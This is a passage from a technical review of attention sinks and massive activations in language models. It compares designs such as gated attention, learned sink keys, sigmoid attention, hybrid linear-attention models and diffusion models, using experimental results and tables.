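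But the sink measurements used 64-token inputs, and the models with few sinks were never trained on predictions that early in a text. These models may have had sinks that only later tokens attended to. The largest activation of 38,470, ten times the baseline, makes this a real possibility. Measuring attention from tokens beyond position 1,024 would show whether the sinks had disappeared.

### Gates and other substitutes for the sink

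Zihan Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that gated attention reduces both sinks and massive activations. A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's residual stream:

$$o'_t = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W_G \tilde h_t) \odot o_t$$

A head with nothing useful to add can set its gate near 0 instead of attending to a token with a near-zero value vector.

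In experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, gates computed from the current residual stream nearly eliminated sinks when each head had its own gate. A single gate shared across heads left a sink ratio of 31.2%, presumably because different heads need to switch off at different tokens. Constant gates and gates that depended only on position left the sink ratio at about its normal level. The location of a sink may therefore depend on position, while how much a head attends to it depends on what the attending token contains.

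Gu and colleagues tried a more direct substitute. They gave every head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero, so that a head could attend to it without adding anything to its output. About 73% of heads used this key as a sink, the sink rate at the first position fell to zero, and validation loss was 3.72 instead of 3.73. The model had no massive activations. When the researchers instead fixed the extra value vector at a large length, the sink returned to the first token. This is strong evidence that heads need a place to put attention without changing their output, and that they use the first token only if the model has nothing better. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have a similar device, which Fu and colleagues describe as a learned term in the denominator of each softmax that works like a hidden sink.

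Another option is to drop the rule that attention weights sum to one. In their small models, Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid for each pair of tokens. Without normalisation, the sink rate was 0.4% and the loss was 3.70. With the same sigmoid weights normalised to sum to one, the sink rate was 30%. Because both models use the sigmoid, comparing them isolates the effect of normalisation well. At 1 billion parameters, the unnormalised version had no massive activations and a sink rate of 2.5%, compared with 45% for softmax. Its loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 compared with 3.07.

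Fu and colleagues kept softmax but then subtracted a small amount from every attention weight and set negative results to zero. For a token that can attend to $i$ tokens, the amount starts at $1/i$ and changes during training. At that starting value, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all ten available tokens adds nothing, because each weight is 0.1 and the subtraction removes all of it. The average attention on the first token fell from 5.5% to 0.2%. Loss rose from 2.62 to 2.64, and the average benchmark score rose from 45.5 to 45.7.

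### Whether an earlier sink helps

Peng and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to make the sink form sooner. Their first method leaves out the training loss at the BOS token, so that the token no longer has to help predict the first word. Their second reserves $k$ channels of the residual stream for the first position. If $m$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks those channels, the model applies the following rule at every layer:

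$$h_1 \leftarrow m \odot h_1, \qquad h_t \leftarrow (1-m) \odot h_t \quad \text{for } t > 1$$

The first token's vector then never shares a channel with any other token's, so later blocks can distinguish it without a massive activation. Vectors at the first position were indeed much shorter, and the sink rate was higher.

The models had about 1.4 billion parameters each, and the ungated ones had larger feed-forward blocks to match the gated model's size. The table shows average accuracy on five tests of common sense and science. The results for 20 billion tokens are from the lowest of three learning rates, and those for 100 billion are averages over the last three saved versions of each model.

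| Design | Sink rate, 20B tokens | Accuracy, 20B tokens | Sink rate, 100B tokens | Accuracy, 100B tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 54% | 52.3% | 86% | 61.6% |
| No loss at the BOS token | 51% | 53.9% | 72% | 61.6% |
| 16 reserved channels | 71% | 54.6% | 93% | 61.3% |
| 32 reserved channels | – | – | 92% | 61.7% |
| Gated attention | 0.5% | 54.6% | 2% | 61.6% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that forming the sink earlier benefits training. Both methods improved accuracy after 20 billion tokens at all three learning rates. By 100 billion tokens the advantage had almost disappeared, although they still describe the methods as consistently better than the baseline. An earlier sink might speed up learning without improving the final model.

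Even the early gains may not come from the sink. Leaving out the BOS loss lowered the sink rate at two of the three learning rates, yet accuracy rose at both. Among the baselines, the one with the lowest sink rate, 33%, had the highest accuracy. The gated models, which had almost no sinks, did as well as those with reserved channels. The common factor in the successful designs may be that the model doesn't have to turn an ordinary first token into a sink.

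Together with the results for gates, sigmoid attention and modified softmax, this is good evidence that language models can perform equally well without sinks if their design provides a substitute. This doesn't mean the sink can be removed from a trained Llama model, because the model's heads have learned to depend on it.

### Linear attention and hybrid models

Linear attention replaces the growing cache of keys and values with a state $S_t$ of fixed size. In its simplest form, which never forgets anything, the state and output are

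$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t S_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} (q_t \cdot k_s)\, v_s$$

In linear attention without normalisation, the weights $q_t \cdot k_s$ don't have to sum to one, so a token whose query matches nothing can receive an output near zero. A model built only from such layers should therefore have little use for a sink. Gu and colleagues trained a small model with weights of this form and found a sink rate of zero, though its loss was 3.99, compared with 3.73 for softmax. Another linear model, with positive weights normalised to sum to one, had a sink rate of 54% and a loss of 4.19. They calculated both rates from each weight's share of the total. These linear models are simpler than current linear-attention designs, so the results are better evidence of the effect of normalisation than of how a modern linear model would behave.

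Many recent models are hybrids that combine linear-attention layers with occasional full-attention layers, which use softmax. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* examines five types of linear attention at two sizes, 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters. With one full-attention layer in every twelve, large activations at the sink token rose to a peak within each run of linear-attention layers and then fell again, instead of forming a long plateau. The peak came directly before the next full-attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases, across prose, scientific papers, maths, code and multilingual text.

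To test whether full attention causes the peaks, the researchers trained 24-layer models with a single full-attention layer at an early, middle or late depth. The peak moved with the layer. With the layer at the middle depth, the peak was visible after 1 billion training tokens and grew as training continued.

This result adds to the explanation based on unmixed attention outputs. In the simple formula above, the first token's output is $(q_1 \cdot k_1)\,v_1$, a multiple of its own value vector, so a linear layer leaves the first token unmixed, as a softmax layer does. The model could therefore identify the first token at any depth, but it produces the large value mainly just before a softmax layer that uses it.

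As more layers use full attention, the peaks merge into a plateau. The researchers measured the size of the activation in the linear layers between two peaks as a share of the smaller peak. These are the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter models.

| Type of linear attention | One full layer in 12 | One in 6 | One in 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RetNet | 19% | 60% | 85% |
| HGRN | 7% | 40% | 93% |
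| Gated Linear Attention | 27% | 52% | 88% |
| DeltaNet | 23% | 45% | 84% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 18% | 27% | 78% |

Part of the increase comes from the measure itself, because a shorter gap gives the activation fewer layers in which to decay. With one full-attention layer in twelve, the average covers ten layers between the peaks, but with one in three it covers a single layer. An activation that lost a fifth of its size at every layer would score 29%, 47% and 64% in the three columns. The results in the last column are well above 64%, so the activation does seem to fade more slowly when full-attention layers are close together.

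In an ordinary transformer, where every layer has full attention, the large value stays roughly constant from an early layer to a late one. The residual stream would preserve the value just as well in a hybrid, but hybrids cancel it soon after use. Persistence across layers therefore depends on training as well as on the adding together of block outputs. Training appears to leave the value in place when another softmax layer will soon use it.

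The same peaks and plateaus appear in 12 public hybrids with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families. Gates on the full-attention layers, which Qwen3.5 has, make the large values much smaller but don't remove the pattern. Setting the four largest values to zero at the input to each full-attention layer cut average accuracy by 22% to 64% in six of the smaller hybrids. As in ordinary transformers, some of this loss may occur because zeroing these values also affects the other channels.

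### Models without a causal mask

Diffusion language models begin with a sequence of mask tokens after the user's prompt, predict all the masked tokens at once, keep the predictions with the highest probability, and repeat until no masks remain. Every token can attend to every other token, including later ones. The first position therefore lacks the property that makes it special in a Llama model, where the first token can attend only to itself and its attention output isn't mixed with information from other tokens.

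Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, found sinks in three such models, but many of them moved as generation went on:

- In LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch as a diffusion model, sinks usually form at punctuation, spaces and end-of-sequence tokens. They often stay for several steps and then vanish, and one lasted for only a single step. In some heads of the deepest layers, masked tokens attend to one sink and finished tokens to another.
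- In Dream-7B, which started from the weights of an ordinary left-to-right model, sinks often begin at the rightmost masked token and shift left as the model fills in words.
- In MMaDA-8B, a model for text and images trained from LLaDA-8B, sinks are less common and mostly stay in one place.

Rulli and colleagues describe LLaDA's sinks as based on meaning and Dream's as based on position. They suggest that Dream inherited its reliance on position from the left-to-right model. But that model would normally have had its sink at the first token, and Dream's sinks start at the other end of the text. The rightmost masked token also has both a particular position and a particular identity, so its role as a sink does not show which of the two matters. The evidence from LLaDA is also ambiguous. Its sinks tend to fall on punctuation and spaces, which carry little meaning of their own and may be useful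 as sinks for that reason.

Blocking attention to the sinks harmed the three diffusion models only slightly, whereas ordinary models are very sensitive to it. Rulli and colleagues attribute the diffusion models' robustness to the lack of a causal mask and to keeping only the most probable predictions at each step. Another possibility is that a model whose sinks already move can quickly use a different token as a sink.

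In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that the moving sinks have short value vectors, as the first token does in an ordinary model. The average length was 2.4 for sinks and 7.6 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.2 and 7.8 in Dream. They then trained diffusion models with an extra token that could attend only to itself but was visible to all the others, like the first token under an ordinary model's causal mask. The table shows average accuracy on the paper's eight tests.

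| Model | Plain | Extra sink token | Gated attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 | 40.6% | 45.8% | 42.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, started from Qwen2.5 | 53.9% | 55.4% | 47.2% |
| 0.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch | 34.4% | 39.9% | 37.7% |

The extra token helped in all three cases. Gating helped both small models but harmed the larger one, perhaps because adding untrained gates to an already trained model disturbed it. Zhang and colleagues argue that a stable sink improves diffusion models because it removes the need to find a new one at every step.

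They also moved the extra token from the front of the sequence to the end, which made almost no difference to accuracy. The average on the five tests they report for this comparison was 46.8% with the token at the front and 46.6% with it at the end. The token kept the same learned embedding in both places, so its fixed identity may have mattered as much as the fact that it could attend only to itself. Training a model in which an ordinary, varying word has the same restriction would separate these two explanations.
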